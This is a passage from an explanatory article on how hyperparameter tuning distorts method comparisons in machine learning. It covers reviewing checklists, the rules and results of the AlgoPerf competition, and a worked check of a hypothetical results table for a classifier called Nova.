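Conferences have turned some of this advice into checklists. The one used by ACL Rolling Review, which handles reviewing for the main language-processing conferences, draws partly on the checklist by Dodge and colleagues. Misleading answers can lead to rejection without review, and readers can use the published answers to look for a paper's description of its hyperparameter search. The first question on the NeurIPS checklist for 2026 is whether a paper's claims match its results, including how far those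 results are likely to generalise. A careful author would replace "our method is better" with something like "our method was better after 20 trials within these ranges". But the careless answers described earlier suggest that many authors complete these checklists without much thought.

### Agreeing on the rules first

A benchmark can settle many of these arguments by fixing the tuning rules before anyone runs an experiment. The main example for training algorithms is AlgoPerf, an open competition run by the engineering consortium MLCommons. The organisers fix the networks, data, hardware and a target for each task. Entrants supply a complete training algorithm, and the organisers measure how long it takes to reach the targets.

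*Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) describes the first competition, which had two tracks. In the external-tuning track, entrants also submitted a search space, which had to be the same for every task. The organisers drew five configurations from it, kept the fastest, repeated this five times and took the median. In the self-tuning track, algorithms ran without external tuning, and any time they spent trying settings counted as training time.

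These rules make entrants responsible for their own search spaces. An entrant loses if the ranges are too wide for five trials or leave out the good settings. It also helps that people enter their own methods, because in an ordinary paper the person tuning the baseline usually hopes it will lose.

The external-tuning winner was a version of Shampoo, which trained about 28% faster than a tuned NAdamW baseline. The self-tuning winner was Schedule-Free AdamW, which averages the weights during training instead of lowering the learning rate on a schedule. It was the only entry in its track to beat the baseline, by about 8%. On the seven tasks that both could train, it was 10% faster than the external-tuning baseline, whose settings were chosen from five configurations.

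The ranking still depended on the tuning rules. Under the external-tuning rules, the self-tuning winner would have come eighth, while a separate version of Schedule-Free AdamW that was allowed five trials came second. The ranking also depended on how results were combined across tasks. AlgoPerf's score rewards algorithms that come close to the fastest time on many tasks. CASPR Adaptive ranked third by average speed-up, but it got a valid time on only four of the eight tasks and came seventh by score.

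The 2026 results from Kasimbeg and colleagues cover 13 self-tuning entries, and Schedule-Free AdamW won again. The runner-up was labelled AdEMAMix, but the slow average that distinguishes AdEMAMix from AdamW needed 500,000 steps to take full effect, and the tasks last only about 8,000 to 113,000. In practice the runner-up was a well-tuned AdamW, though a reader who saw only the names would have credited AdEMAMix with second place. Another entry that did use the slow average came twelfth.

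Fixed rules don't remove the influence of tuning either, because entrants still choose their own settings. Two Muon entries scored 0.285 and 0.423, and their hyperparameters explain most of the difference. AlgoPerf also takes far too much compute to be a routine check. Scoring one external-tuning entry took about 3,500 hours, or almost five months, on a machine with eight GPUs.

### Checking a table step by step

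For most papers, then, readers have to judge the tuning themselves. This takes a few steps:

1. Find out who tuned the baseline, and whether they did it on this dataset.
2. Look for the ranges and the number of trials, and check whether the best value was at the edge of its range.
3. Look up the best score anyone has published for the baseline on the same data and split.
4. Compare the gap that remains with the noise.
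5. Compare it with what tuning has gained for similar baselines.

How much a lead means depends heavily on how the baseline was tuned. Johnson and Zhang had tuned their SVM's penalty on the review data, and better features later raised its score by less than a point. CAML and LoRA had run with borrowed settings, and tuning raised their scores by 10 and 13 points. These three cases use different scales, so they don't give a typical figure. But a 2-point lead over a carefully tuned baseline is stronger evidence for a new method than the same lead over one with borrowed settings.

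Suppose a paper introduces a classifier called Nova, tests it on 2,000 reviews and claims a new state of the art:

| Method | Accuracy | Source of the score | Trials | Best learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nova | 88.4 | authors' own search | 40 | inside the range |
| Baseline P | 87.6 | authors' own search | 40 | top of the range |
| Baseline Q | 85.9 | earlier paper | not stated | not stated |
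| Baseline R | 79.0 | authors' own search | 20 | inside the range |

With 2,000 test reviews, the difference between two independent scores near 88% has a standard error of about 1 point, so a lead of less than about 2 points could easily be due to chance. Differences between training runs would add to this uncertainty.

The table gives no good reason to think Nova is better than P. Nova's 0.8-point lead is well within the noise, and P's best learning rate was the highest one tried, so an even higher rate might have improved its score.

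The lead over Q is 2.5 points, more than sampling error would normally produce, but Q's score was copied. Suppose another paper reports 87.8% for Q on the same split. Nova's lead would then be only 0.6 points. The higher score may be partly luck, especially if many papers have tested Q and we picked the best result, but it still puts Nova's advantage over Q in doubt.

R trails Nova by 9.4 points, or by 8.3 if we use R's best published score, 80.1%. Nova had twice as many trials, so by the rule for unequal budgets, the extra tuning might explain its win. But if the paper includes a tuning curve showing that R's expected best rose only from 78.7% after 10 trials to 79.0% after 20, another 20 trials in the same ranges would be very unlikely to add 8 points. R could then catch up only if the search left out something important, such as a much better set of features.

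So Nova is probably better than R, but nobody has shown that it is better than P or Q. To support the claim of a new state of the art, the paper would need to try higher learning rates for P, run its own search for Q, and use a larger test set. If P's score stayed at 87.6%, it would take about 13,000 reviews to distinguish a 0.8-point lead from chance.
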